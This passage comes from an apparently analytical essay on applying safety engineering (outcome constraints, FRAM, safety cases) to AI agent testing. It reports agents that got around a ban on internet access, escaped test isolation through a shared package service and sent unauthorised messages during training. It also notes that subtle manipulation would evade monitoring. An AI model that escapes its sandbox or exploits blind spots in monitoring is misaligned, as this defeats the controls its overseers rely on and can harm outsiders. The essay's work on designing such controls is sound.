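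One exercise with 21 attacks is not enough to estimate a general miss rate. But the attackers had used a modified form of the same method, and their list included the missing hazard. People could therefore find it with the method, and using a second team with a different aim was a practical way to find what the first had overlooked.

### Limiting outcomes without predicting the route

Defenders of these methods can reply that engineers don't have to foresee how a system will reach a dangerous state in order to forbid that state. Cruise, for example, could simply have required its car to stay still after a collision. A developer could write a similar requirement for its tests:

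*If an agent in an isolated test reaches any computer outside the test environment, the system must stop every agent in that test within one minute.*

An engineer can check this by having a harmless program make such a connection and timing the shutdown. The requirement applies whichever flaw the agents exploit, including undiscovered ones. It would probably have ended the run on 27 June, because it leaves no decision to the person on call. False alarms would also interrupt expensive work, so staff would be tempted to loosen the requirement, as an analyst using FRAM would expect.

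Carlucci and colleagues write three levels of constraints, which require the system to prevent the hazardous state, detect and correct it if it occurs, and repair the damage if it causes a loss. For example, if an agent works faster than its supervisors can review its output, the system must slow it down or hold back the output until they catch up. Analysts can write these constraints without a theory of why the agent does what it does. Barrett and colleagues add that even a failed attempt to design such controls could be useful, because it might show that nobody should build the system.

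Forbidding an outcome does not prevent it, however. OpenAI had already forbidden these agents from accessing the internet, but they got around the restriction. The separate test environments all relied on one internal service for software packages, so that service could cause the isolation of many agents to fail at once, which is a common-cause failure. OpenAI now says that controls must overlap and be independent of one another, and that developers should keep using their own AI agents to try to break those controls.

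Developers might also set out their limits in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Touzet and colleagues caution that a safety case does not replace building scenarios. It would also have to start early, since OpenAI's agents left their first unauthorised messages during training runs in May, on models that the company never meant to release. If a safety case for a training run considered only losses to the developer, every step of its argument could be correct and it would still leave out losses to outsiders such as Hugging Face.

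Limits on outcomes work best where a machine can detect the outcome. For example, a developer can monitor a test for connections to outside computers and stop it at the first one. The developer has no comparable signal for manipulation, because a model might shift people's opinions slightly in each of a million conversations without any single conversation seeming like a reason to stop.
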